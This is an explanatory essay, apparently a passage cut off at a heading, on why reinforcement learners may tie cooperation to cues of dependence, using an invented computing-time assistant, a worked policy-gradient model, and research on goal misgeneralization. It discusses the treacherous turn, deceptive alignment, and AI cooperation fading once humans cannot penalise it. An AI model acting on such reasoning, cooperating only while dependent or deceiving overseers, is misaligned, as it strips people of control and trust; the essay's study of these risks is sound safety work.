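# Why learners may condition cooperation on the cues that predicted its reward

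## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Systems trained this way tend to rely on whatever accompanied the high scores, whether or not their designers thought it mattered. If cooperating earned a system reward only while it was weak or needed others, signs of weakness or need may become part of what triggers its cooperation, and it may cooperate less when those signs disappear.

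This section uses an invented example to explain the terms. A company trains an AI assistant to run data analyses and gives it a budget of computing time. Programs in other departments supply the data, and any of them can stop. The designers want the assistant to lend spare computing time to any program that can use it, and in training they reward it each time it lends. Later the company installs the same assistant in an office that collects its own data. Other programs still request computing time, but the assistant needs nothing from them. The question is whether it will keep lending.

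The assistant's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Where the assistant is a language model, the whole model is the policy, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over outputs. So, given a particular request, the assistant lends with some probability. Reward is the number that the designers' scoring procedure assigns to what the assistant did. A gradient update then slightly changes the assistant's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Thousands of these updates, rather than a written rule such as "lend to anyone who can use the time", raise the probability of lending in the situations that training contained. Their effect on lending in other situations is a by-product.

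A feature is a property of the input that the system represents and can use in choosing an action, such as the size of a request or the fact that the sender is a supplier. Features occur together, and reward does not distinguish between them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned the same reward whether the network was tracking the colour or the shape. When they later gave the networks a choice between pairs of other objects, shape tended to influence the choice more strongly than colour. Shape was the more salient feature. Salience is how strongly a feature registers in the learner, and therefore how fast training attaches behaviour to it.

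A cue is a feature that was present when training rewarded a behaviour and that can come to trigger that behaviour. A learner is dependent when it needs others' help, or when others can penalise it, so that it benefits from cooperating. Cues and dependence are easy to confuse. The suppliers' ability to cut the assistant off is a fact about the company, and the word "supplier" at the head of a message is a cue to that fact. Training can attach lending only to something in the input, such as that word.

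The move to the new office is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets later. Such a shift exposes spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and reward that hold in training but not in later use. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes the features involved as predictive in training but not causally related to the task. If the assistant has learned to lend because the sender is a supplier, it relies on a proxy feature. A proxy feature stands in for the one the designers meant the assistant to use, which here is that the sender has a use for the time.

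Suppose the assistant now hoards computing time while running its analyses as well as ever. This would be goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from failures of capability, in which a system in new surroundings does nothing sensible. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the system must still be capable of the intended task, so an assistant that had forgotten how to transfer computing time would not qualify. Their definition identifies the "goal" by the system's behaviour and does not require an inner desire.

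### The argument

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Training rewarded the system for cooperating.
2. It did so only under dependence.
3. The system can represent dependence, or some reliable sign of it.
4. Training attaches behaviour to features that predicted reward.
5. Therefore the system's cooperation may weaken when dependence ends.

All four premises are empirical, though in different ways. Premises 1 and 2 concern a particular training history. They hold for the invented assistant by stipulation, but someone would have to examine a real system's training tasks to check whether they hold there.

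The evidence for Premise 3, which concerns what the trained system contains, is so far indirect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In all six models studied, a probe could separate prompts that tested the model from prompts typical of real use, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the internal activity along the probe's direction also changed how often several of the models mentioned being under test, so the representation could affect output. Relative power is closer to needing someone than being under test is. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that most of the language models given unequal roles, such as principal and teacher, behaved differently according to status. If a model can register which party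 is the principal, it can plausibly also register who controls its data.

Premise 4 has a mathematical core, which the next section explains, but how far the premise holds for large models has to be determined by experiment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a version of it as its main heuristic, which is that, other things equal, policies are more likely to learn goals that are "more consistently correlated with reward". The heuristic does not favor either cue in the assistant's case, because the sender being a supplier and the sender having a use for the time accompanied reward equally often.

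Training also need not tie behavior to a single feature. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on harmful examples shifts a language model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies that depend on features of the context, such as a code template. One model, trained on data that included 10% insecure code, gave no misaligned answers on standard tests but gave some when the prompt contained a coding trigger. Training could likewise make lending more likely in general, and even more likely when a supplier asks. The conclusion is therefore only that cooperation "may weaken", because the premises don't imply that it would disappear.

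### Three training situations

Premise 2 is ambiguous. "Only under dependence" is true if training never contained an independent assistant, or if it contained one but withheld the reward for lending. Discussions of the argument often treat these very different training histories as the same, and sometimes also include a third in which premise 2 is false. The table compares two candidate policies, "lend to anyone who can use the time" and "lend to suppliers who can use the time".

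| What training contained | What earned reward when no partner mattered | Which policy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Constant cue: every request came from a supplier | The case never arose | Neither |
| Varying cue, reward only under dependence | Keeping the time | Lend to suppliers |
| Varying cue, reward throughout | Lending | Lend to anyone |

When the cue is constant, training does not distinguish between the two policies. A feature that never varies is not correlated with anything, so "predicted" in premise 4 is, strictly speaking, too strong for this case. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally calls a training situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such situations never provide a signal against pursuing the proxy. Shah and colleagues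 explain that the policy learned then depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to prefer some policies over others that fit the training data equally well, and on accidents such as the random starting values of its parameters.

A learned behavior can fade or persist once the reason for it is gone. Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters that chase it. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. When moved to 200-step episodes, this agent destroyed the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. If monsters stand for dependence and shields for lending, this is like an agent that keeps lending after the dependence has ended. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, learned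 to leave the shields alone once the monsters were gone.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) got the reverse outcome from a language model. They rewarded correct answers to quiz questions that all carried one label. Accuracy under that label rose from 40% to 63%, while on identical questions under another label it fell from 40% to zero because the model refused to answer. The model could still answer the questions, but the label determined whether it did. The experiment was set up to produce this result, as they acknowledge. Earlier training had given the model only two ways of responding, each of which answered under one label and refused under the other, so answering under both was not an option. Training with a constant cue can therefore make behavior strictly conditional on that cue if the learner starts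 with conditional policies, but the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training starts from anything similar.

If the cue varied during training and lending was rewarded only when the assistant depended on the borrower, an assistant that stops lending in the new office has learned exactly what training rewarded. If the designers wanted it to lend to everyone, their reward was misspecified, meaning that it did not match their preferences, and "goal misgeneralization" is the wrong diagnosis. Designers could misspecify the reward this way unintentionally, for example by scoring the assistant only on how many analyses it finished. Lending to suppliers would then keep the data coming, but lending to anyone else would use computing time without helping the assistant finish analyses.

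If training includes requests from programs that supply nothing, and lending to them is also rewarded, a policy of lending only to suppliers loses reward on each of those requests, and gradient updates raise the probability of lending to non-suppliers too. This correction can fail when such requests are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still pass as a success if the share of situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than the shortfall from perfect reward that training tolerates. For example, if one request in a thousand comes from a non-supplier, an assistant that ignores those requests loses only a thousandth of the available reward. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, and in practice a small share of distinguishing situations is sometimes enough to correct the policy. Langosco and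 colleagues trained agents on a video game whose coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to run right and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. It is harder to vary whether a powerful system depends on others, because designers cannot safely give it real independence during training.

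### Cue-conditioned and strategic cooperation

Cue-conditioned cooperation is cooperation that occurs only or mostly when a particular cue is present. Game theorists use a similar term, conditional cooperation, to mean cooperating if others do. They usually study it in social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

It also differs from strategic cooperation, in which an agent works out that cooperating is to its advantage for now. The classic statement is Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which, as the encyclopedia entry *Treacherous Turn* summarises it, an AI behaves cooperatively while weak and pursues its own values once it is strong enough to be unstoppable. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to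 honour a deal it made early on, because by then nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Ngo and colleagues describe a version that arises during training, called deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves in high-reward ways mainly because doing so serves some other goal. In all these cases, the agent needs a goal that extends beyond the present task, some knowledge of its own circumstances, and the ability to plan.

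A cue-conditioned cooperator can cooperate without forecasting what others might do. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes a system's motivations, gives the example of a pattern that triggers a grabbing movement whenever the system detects trash nearby. If grabbing then earns reward, training strengthens the pattern. "If a supplier asks, lend" could be a pattern of the same kind.

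The two kinds of cooperator can look identical in training, but a follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards. The difference shows when the cue no longer matches the payoff. If the company tells the assistant that it has its own data from now on, but incoming messages still contain the word "supplier", the cue-conditioned assistant goes on lending, while the strategic one has reason to stop. If instead the word is removed but the suppliers can still cut off the data, a strategic assistant that knows this keeps lending, while a cue-conditioned one may stop and risk losing the data. Comparing behaviour on the same task with and without a cue is a counterfactual test. A drop in cooperation alone cannot distinguish the two kinds, as some human figures illustrate. *Large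 language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that people dividing a sum typically offer 40 to 50% when the recipient can reject the split and leave both with nothing, and 20 to 30% when the recipient has no veto. The gap could equally reflect a calculation about rejection or a habit of generosity that the other person's veto strengthens. Neither a purely strategic sharer nor one whose habit depends entirely on the veto would still offer 20 to 30% without it.

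Narrow patterns may not dominate in capable systems. *The behavioral selection model* points out that they do badly in new situations for which the system has no ready-made pattern, so varied training should shift influence towards more general motivations, including the pursuit of reward and scheming. If so, broader training might replace cue-conditioned cooperation with strategic cooperation, which would also be worrying. However, the essay considers it plausible that real training offers so few kinds of incentive that a patchwork of narrow patterns could survive.

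Two recent arguments reach a similar conclusion about dependence without using premise 4. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI as bargaining parties. Without alignment, humans stay as well off as they were before AI only while the AI depends on what they supply or they can impose costs that are large relative to what it can produce. This argument concerns incentives, so it would apply even to an AI that had never been trained, provided it acted on its payoffs. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study selection among AI lineages, which are families of systems that share weights and infrastructure. If people preferentially restore helpful systems after a shared failure, helpfulness can spread. Once lineages can restore themselves well enough, selection favours none of it, however accurately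 people choose which systems to restore. This change happens across a population, so helpful systems could become rare over generations even if no individual system changed its behaviour when a cue disappeared.

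## How gradient updates tie cooperation to a cue

Premise 4 of the argument is that training attaches behaviour to features that predicted reward. A model with two adjustable weights is enough to derive this. It also shows why the same rewards can lead to anything from near-universal cooperation to almost none once the cue is gone. Real systems have millions or billions of weights, so the percentages below illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

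### A learner with two weights

When a program asks the invented assistant for computing time, the assistant either lends it (cooperates) or keeps it (defects). Let it lend with probability

p = σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88%, 4 becomes 98% and −2 becomes 12%. The number v measures how inclined the assistant is to lend, and it has two parts:

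v = w₀ + w₁ · s · d.

Here d is 1 when the assistant depends on the sender and 0 when it does not. By assumption, the word "supplier" appears exactly when the assistant depends on the sender, so d also indicates whether this cue is present. The number s is the cue's salience. Training adjusts the general weight w₀, which contributes to v on every request, and the cue weight w₁, which contributes only when the cue is present.

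Lending earns a reward of 1 and keeping earns 0. Policy gradient methods learn from such rewards by moving the weights in the direction that raises expected reward. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a rule for a learner of exactly this form. After each action, every weight changes by

learning rate × reward × (action − p) × the weight's own input,

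where the action is 1 for lending and 0 for keeping. The general weight's input is always 1 and the cue weight's input is s·d. If the assistant keeps the time, the reward is zero and nothing changes. If it lends, w₀ rises in proportion to 1 − p and w₁ in proportion to (1 − p)·s·d. Since it lends with probability p, the average update is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (1, s·d).

This is also the gradient of expected reward. Expected reward here is p, and differentiating p with respect to the two weights gives the same two numbers.

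If every training request comes from a supplier, d is always 1 and the average update is proportional to (1, s), so on average the two weights change in a fixed ratio. The rule does not depend on which input was the designers' reason for giving the reward. A weight changes if its input was present during a rewarded action, and it changes more if that input was strong.

Salience increases the cue's effect on v in two ways. At s = 3, each update raises the cue weight three times as much as the general weight, and each unit of cue weight adds three units to v. The cue's share of the total rise in v is therefore s²/(1 + s²), which is half at s = 1 and nine tenths at s = 3.

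Practical versions of the rule often subtract a baseline from the reward, such as a running average of past rewards. Keeping the time then also produces an update, because it earned less than usual, but that update points in the same direction, and the baseline doesn't change the average update.

Training can reinforce lending even if designers did not reward it specifically. In tasks with many steps, Williams's rule multiplies a single final reward by the sum of the terms for each step, so a successful episode reinforces every action in it. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) likewise notes that commonly used methods for training language models that score only the outcome assign uniform credit to everything the model did on the way. An assistant that lent time to a supplier during a successful analysis would become more likely to lend, and the cue weight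 would rise, even if the lending had contributed nothing to the analysis.

### Taking the cue away

Suppose training continues until v = 4, so that the assistant lends on 98% of supplier requests. If both weights start at zero and s = 1, both end at 2. Without the cue, v falls to 2 and the assistant still lends 88% of the time. If s = 3, the general weight ends at only 0.4 and the cue weight at 1.2, so v = 0.4 + 3 × 1.2 = 4. Without the cue, v falls to 0.4 and the assistant lends 60% of the time, little more than the 50% it began with.

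An assistant may also start out unlikely to cooperate, perhaps because earlier training rewarded hoarding. If w₀ starts at −2, training must raise v by 6. At s = 1, the general weight receives half of that rise and ends at 1, which gives 73% cooperation without the cue. At s = 3, it receives a tenth and ends at −1.4, which gives 20%.

So far, the absence of the cue has only removed a term from v. A network might instead represent "supplier" and "not a supplier" as opposite ends of one scale, so that independence is coded as d = −1. Removing the cue then subtracts from v the amount its presence added. With zero starting weights and s = 3, v falls to 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2, and cooperation falls to 4%.

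| Starting w₀ | Salience s | Final w₀ and w₁ | Lending with the cue | Without it, coded 0 | Without it, coded −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 and 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 0.4 and 1.2 | 98% | 60% | 4% |
| −2 | 1 | 1 and 3 | 98% | 73% | 12% |
| −2 | 3 | −1.4 and 1.8 | 98% | 20% | 0.1% |

All these assistants behave identically on supplier requests by the end of training. How independence is coded makes no difference during training, because independence never occurs there. Salience does change the speed of learning, with v rising five times as fast at s = 3 as at s = 1. But a higher learning rate would have the same effect, so a steep learning curve doesn't show that the cue is salient.

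More training slightly increases cooperation without the cue. With zero starting weights and s = 3, continuing until v = 8 raises it from 60% to 69%. Further gains are slow because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as lending becomes certain. For the assistant in the last row to lend half the time without the cue, v with the cue would have to reach 18. At a small fixed learning rate, that takes nearly 900,000 times as many updates as reaching v = 4 did.

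Several weak signs of dependence can have the same effect as one striking sign. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) counts repetition among the things that make a feature more available to a model. Here, nine separate signs with salience 1 account for nine tenths of the rise in v, the same share as one sign with salience 3. Deleting one of the nine lowers lending only from 98% to 97%, while deleting all nine lowers it to 60%. A test that removed only the word "supplier" could therefore miss the condition.

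The same reasoning applies to whatever stays the same between the old office and the new one. If every request shares nine features of salience 1, such as its format and a statement of what the time is for, these together receive as much credit as a cue with s = 3, and cooperation without the cue returns to 88%. The cue's effect therefore depends on its salience relative to everything else that accompanied the reward.

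### What reward leaves open

When every request comes from a supplier, all pairs of weights on the line w₀ + s·w₁ = 4 earn the same reward. With w₀ = 4 and w₁ = 0, the assistant lends to 98% of those who ask, whether or not they are suppliers. With w₀ = −4 and s·w₁ = 8, it lends to 98% of suppliers and 2% of everyone else.

Training stops at the point on the line nearest to where it began, because the update direction (1, s) is perpendicular to the line. This holds for linear models in general. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that gradient descent on a linear regression can never move in a direction orthogonal to the training data, so it is biased towards the optimum closest to its starting weights. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) derives the related result that such training will often converge to the smallest weights that fit the data exactly,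 but cautions that small weights do not reliably predict good performance on new data. Similarly, there is no particular reason to expect the solution nearest the assistant's starting weights to be the one its designers wanted.

The problem extends well beyond linear models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain. In its examples, from medical imaging, language processing, genomics and other fields, some predictors that scored about equally well on such data behaved very differently in use. Held-out data can't show whether a predictor depends on a constant cue, because the cue is present in those data too.

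Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning over several steps in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, using controllers that steer a simple linear system back to zero. When the starting states used in training do not cover all directions, infinitely many controllers minimize the training objective, and their behavior from other starting states can differ arbitrarily. Which one the policy gradient finds depends on exploration, meaning how far the system moves from the training states into new directions. With too little exploration, the controller's skill does not carry over to new starting states at all. In a setting that Razin and colleagues built to encourage exploration, it can carry over perfectly.

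Their result complicates the two-weight model in two ways. First, policy gradient over many steps does not generally find the smallest weights, so we can safely assume that training finds the solution nearest to the starting weights only for one-step decisions like the assistant's. Second, a cue present at the start of every episode may disappear before the end. If the assistant receives all its data halfway through a task and requests keep arriving, the second half gives it some unplanned experience of independence.

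### When the cue varies

If half the requests now come from programs that supply nothing, and the designers reward keeping the time on those, reward directly trains the learner to condition lending on the cue. On these requests d = 0, so the cue weight's input is zero and the weight cannot move. The reward for keeping therefore lowers only w₀. Starting from zero weights, the average pushes on w₀ from the two kinds of request cancel exactly, so the first net update changes only the cue weight. Lending to 98% of suppliers and 2% of non-suppliers requires w₀ = −4 and s·w₁ = 8. Salience affects only how fast training moves towards such a policy.

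If the designers reward lending on every request instead, non-supplier requests raise w₀. For example, if the reluctant assistant with a salient cue (weights −1.4 and 1.8 after supplier-only training) is then trained on non-supplier requests until it lends on 98% of those too, w₀ rises from −1.4 to 4. The assistant now lends on more than 99.9% of supplier requests, so in practice its lending no longer depends on whether the request comes from a supplier.

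The cue weight, however, is still 1.8. Suppose later tasks without suppliers reward the assistant for keeping its time and bring w₀ down to zero. The assistant then lends time to half of non-suppliers and to more than 99% of suppliers. Rewarding cooperation under independence had hidden the fact that the assistant's cooperation still depended on the cue, and further training exposed it again.

How independence is coded also affects the repair. If it is coded as −1, rewarding lending to non-suppliers lowers the cue weight, and a balanced mixture of the two kinds of request can drive the weight to zero, leaving an unconditional policy. Training the same reluctant assistant on non-suppliers alone, until it granted 98% of their requests, would push the weight past zero and cut lending to suppliers to about 1%. This training would also start very slowly, because the assistant at first lends to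 a non-supplier about once in 900 requests, and a reward for lending has no effect until it lends.

Real training data are rarely balanced. Suppose 95% of requests come from suppliers, independence registers as −1, and lending always earns the reward. The first update is then proportional to (1, 0.9s), so the cue weight changes nine tenths as much as it would have if the cue had never varied. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) derives the same factor for linear classifiers, 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of the time that a feature agrees with the right answer. In its example, gradient descent stopped after a finite time uses the misleading feature, although the solution that unlimited training approaches does not use it at all. The exceptions eventually correct the error, at a rate proportional to how common they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues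 prove that a proxy can survive training when the exceptions are rare.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young extend this kind of model to any number of features and several stages of training. They wanted to predict an agent's choices in the maze experiments from its training history. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training on ten hidden variables, w, in place of the agent's 4.8 million parameters.

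Each object has a list of features φ, with a 1 for every feature it possesses. Its value to the agent is v = φ · Sw, and the agent pursues it, when nothing else is on offer, with probability σ(v). The saliency matrix S does the work that s did above. Brown and Young also add a small bonus for unpredictability, weighted by a number τ, to the reward. The gradient is then

(1 − τv) × σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × Sᵀφ.

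The middle factor is p(1 − p). The factor 1 − τv reaches zero at v = 1/τ, which stops training, so stopping at v = 4 corresponds to τ = 0.25. The last factor is the update direction. For a request with a general feature and a cue, and a diagonal matrix S with entries 1 and s, Sᵀφ is (1, s).

Since this direction stays the same throughout a stage, Brown and Young can write down where the stage ends if it runs to convergence:

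new w = old w + [(1/τ − old v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ.

The numerator is the shortfall in value that training must make up, and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the squared length of the update direction, which is 1 + s² for the assistant. For the reluctant assistant with s = 3, the shortfall is 6 and the squared length is 10, so training adds 0.6 × (1, 3) to the starting weights (−2, 0) and arrives at (−1.4, 1.8), as in the table. The weights that give the trained object a value of 1/τ form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of the straight line above. Training projects the old weights onto this hyperplane, and a second stage projects the result onto another.

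The matrix also determines how training on one object affects the value of others. Starting from zero weights, that effect is proportional to φ′ · SSᵀφ, where φ′ lists the features of the other object, so SSᵀ acts as a table of similarities. Its diagonal entries give the strength of each feature. Its off-diagonal entries measure confusion between features, which causes training on one to raise or lower the value of another that was never rewarded. An assistant trained on suppliers might become more generous to customers if its network represents the two similarly.

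In the fitted matrix, the diagonal entry is 8.9 for a cross shape and 1.6 for the colour black. With zero starting weights, the formula attributes 87% of a black cross's value to its shape and 13% to its colour. That is close to the nine-to-one split at s = 3, so a salience of 3 is not unreasonably high, at least for small networks that learn from images.

Brown and Young's treatment of a second, unrewarded object implies that competition between requests can shift credit towards the cue, even when suppliers appear in every episode. Suppose a supplier and a non-supplier compete for the same spare time, and only lending to the supplier earns a reward. The gradient then gains a term that lowers the value of every feature of the non-supplier's request, including those it shares with the supplier's. In the two-weight model, starting from zero weights, the first update is proportional to (1, 2s)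 instead of (1, s). As training continues, the push on the general weight shrinks in line with the chance that the assistant lends to neither.

Projection also explains why the effects of early training persist. Each training stage moves the weights only along its own update direction, so their components perpendicular to that direction stay the same. For example, the reluctant assistant's general weight stays close to its initial −2 because supplier-only training could reach v = 4 mostly by raising the cue weight.

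Early training can also block later learning. If an earlier stage had left the cue weight at 1 and the general weight at zero, then at s = 3 a supplier's request would already have a value of 3, leaving a shortfall of only 1. The general weight would gain a tenth of that shortfall, and the assistant would lend 52% of the time without the cue, compared with 60% if both weights had started at zero. The Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning, which inspired the method, predicts the same kind of blocking.

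Training in the reverse order keeps cooperation from depending on the cue. If an assistant first learns to lend to non-suppliers, up to v = 4, it has no shortfall left when suppliers appear, so its cue weight stays at zero. In the mazes, the method predicted behaviour almost as well when it ignored the order of the stages, but clearly worse when it ignored every stage except the last. Designers should therefore probably care more about what training contains than about its order.

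### What a linear model leaves out

The two-weight model has fixed features, whereas a deep network learns its own. This difference is small when the network is very wide or its starting weights are large, because its internal features then barely change during training and it behaves like a linear model with many fixed features. In that case, a function called the neural tangent kernel measures how much an update on one input changes the output on another. In the two-weight model, the kernel is 1 + s² between two supplier requests and 1 between a supplier's request and a non-supplier's, so at s = 3 a tenth of what the assistant learns from suppliers carries over to non-suppliers.

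Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use this kernel to analyse data in which most examples share a misleading feature. Networks learn such features faster, and the features keep more influence after training converges, provided that examples vary within each group. For example, if two groups with nothing in common contain 95% and 5% of the examples, and the average example in each has length 1, the paper's formula gives the large group's direction about seven times the weight of the small group's when the within-group variance is 0.5. When the variance is 0.01, the two weights are nearly equal. Lim and colleagues proved this for linear networks and found similar behaviour in a small nonlinear network and a standard image classifier.

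Small starting weights, however, change the outcome. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simple two-layer network and shows that, as the starting weights shrink, training favours solutions that use few features over solutions near the starting weights. In the assistant's case, such a network would put all the credit on the more salient input. For any s above 1, the general weight would stay near zero and lending without the cue would stay at 50%. For any s below 1, the cue would get no credit and lending would remain at 98%. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) adds that, in classification, a network with large starting weights also reaches this few-feature regime if training runs long enough.

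How much the assistant relies on the cue also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Developers usually train large models with Adam, which rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient, so both of the assistant's weights would rise equally, however salient the cue. If every step worked this way, both weights would end at 1 when s = 3, and the assistant would lend without the cue 73% of the time instead of 60%. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a related difference for a two-layer nonlinear network, where plain gradient descent came to rely on a single input dimension while the sign-only version of Adam used both informative ones.

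Nonlinearity can increase a network's reliance on a salient cue. Hermann and colleagues built artificial data with two features that varied separately and found that linear models showed little bias towards the more available one. This is consistent with the worked example, because a linear model can compensate for a difference in strength when the data determine how much weight each feature deserves, which they don't do when the cue is constant. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, and greater depth increased it, to the point where networks could prefer an available feature to one that predicted the answer better. A salient cue may therefore keep some influence in a deep network even when training includes evidence against it.

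The two-weight learner can earn reward on non-supplier requests only by raising the general weight. A large network with many incidental features can instead memorise the few exceptions and keep using the cue for everything else. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that this can happen even in a linear classifier with an input that predicts the answer perfectly. If the exceptions are few, the shortcut strong and the inputs numerous, gradient training approaches a solution that relies more on the shortcut than on that input, because the shortcut plus a little memorised noise requires smaller weights.

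Brown and Young acknowledge that their model is also limited because it adds up the values of separate features. A network could learn something more like a switch, with one routine for suppliers and an unrelated one for everybody else. The two routines would then share no general weight, and we might learn nothing about the second from training on supplier requests. Brown and Young also tested only one architecture with one training algorithm, and trained each agent once.

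The pull towards the starting point is the part of the linear picture with the most direct support in language models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that in a simplified setting, with rewards of 0 or 1, policy gradient converges to the optimal policy closest to the initial one. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. They then trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning left its scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, lowered those scores even when the two methods did similarly well on the new task. They argue that the difference arises because reinforcement learning reweights outputs the model already produces, as the assistant's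 updates do.

If so, much depends on how a language model treats independent partners before anyone rewards it for cooperating. In the two-weight model, an assistant that starts at w₀ = 2 already lends 88% of the time, and after training it lends 90% of the time without the cue, even at s = 3. Experimenters can create such starting points deliberately. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), for example, fine-tunes models towards or away from a target behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. However, the benchmarks of Shenfeld and colleagues were very different from the trained tasks. A request from a non-supplier closely resembles a request from a supplier, so training on one is much more likely to change how a model handles the other, in a direction that depends on the model's features.

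## Arguments for and against a learned condition when the cue never varied

When every training request comes from a supplier, a policy of lending to anyone earns the same reward as a policy of lending only to suppliers. Any argument that training will favour one of them must therefore rest on something else, such as the concepts the system started with or how an update on one task changes behaviour on another. Theorists have argued for both sides, and most of their arguments depend on how the system represents its situation.

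### Representing dependence

A system can make its cooperation conditional on dependence only if it has a feature that represents whether it depends on others. A system trained from scratch is unlikely to learn such a feature if the cue never varies. An agent that needed others in every episode would gain nothing from tracking whether it needed them, because the answer would always be the same and could not help it choose an action.

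Language models are different because developers first train them to predict human text, where who depends on whom varies all the time. To predict how a tenant and a landlord will act, for example, a model has to register how much each needs the other. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model continuing a story about a woman who asks a former colleague for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The model wrote that he gave her a lukewarm reference, which required some representation of what each of them wanted.

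Applying such a concept to itself is a further step for a model, and is easiest when the prompt specifies who controls what. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a game in which a dominant "king" and subordinate "peasants" draw on a shared resource. Renaming them "Agent D" and "Agent A" made no statistically detectable difference in either model tested. As the dominant agent, GPT-4o-mini still took 98.3% and the resource collapsed within about a round, while GPT-4o still took 30% and the resource lasted all 12 rounds. The models were apparently responding to the rules rather than to the portrayal of kings in literature.

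When the prompt doesn't describe the arrangement, the model has to know its own circumstances and use that knowledge. Ngo and colleagues call this skill situational awareness and treat it as a matter of degree. It includes knowing how people will respond to the model's behaviour, which comes close to knowing whether they can penalise it. They found that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of their questions on subjects such as its own architecture and training, but they are mainly concerned with systems that use such knowledge without being prompted.

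A model that cannot represent its dependence could still condition lending on a surface cue such as the word "supplier". This would make it unreliable, but gaining power would not in itself make it less cooperative. The argument that cooperation fades with power therefore applies most directly to systems that understand their own position. It applies to other systems only if the surface cues happen to disappear when the dependence does.

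### Correlation with reward

Ngo and colleagues propose a heuristic that policies are likelier to learn goals more consistently correlated with reward. They use it to explain how a system could acquire goals its developers did not intend, including through spurious correlations. They expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many of these correlations, but not all. For example, so many tasks require acquiring resources that training might reinforce it as a goal in its own right. Dependence could survive more varied training for a similar reason. Developers can vary the topic, language and length of tasks, but people control the hardware and decide what earns reward in all of them.

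This explains why the correlation might persist, but as long as training covers only lending, the heuristic still favours neither policy. It becomes more informative when training covers other behaviour too. Suppose the assistant also earns reward for refusing some requests, such as one from a program that would use the time to copy confidential files. "Lend to anyone" no longer fits the rewards perfectly, but "do what those who can penalise me want" and "lend where it does no harm" both do. An assistant with the first of these two goals would have no reason to lend once nobody could penalise it, while the second goal makes no reference to penalties.

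Scoring errors could break this tie. Ngo and colleagues point out that when supervisors base rewards on false beliefs, being convincing earns more reward than telling the truth. Likewise, if the company's supervisors sometimes reward harmful lending by mistake, satisfying them earns more reward than lending harmlessly. The heuristic can therefore support a learned condition, but only if the dependence is constant and the rewards are also flawed.

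### Selection among equally rewarded patterns

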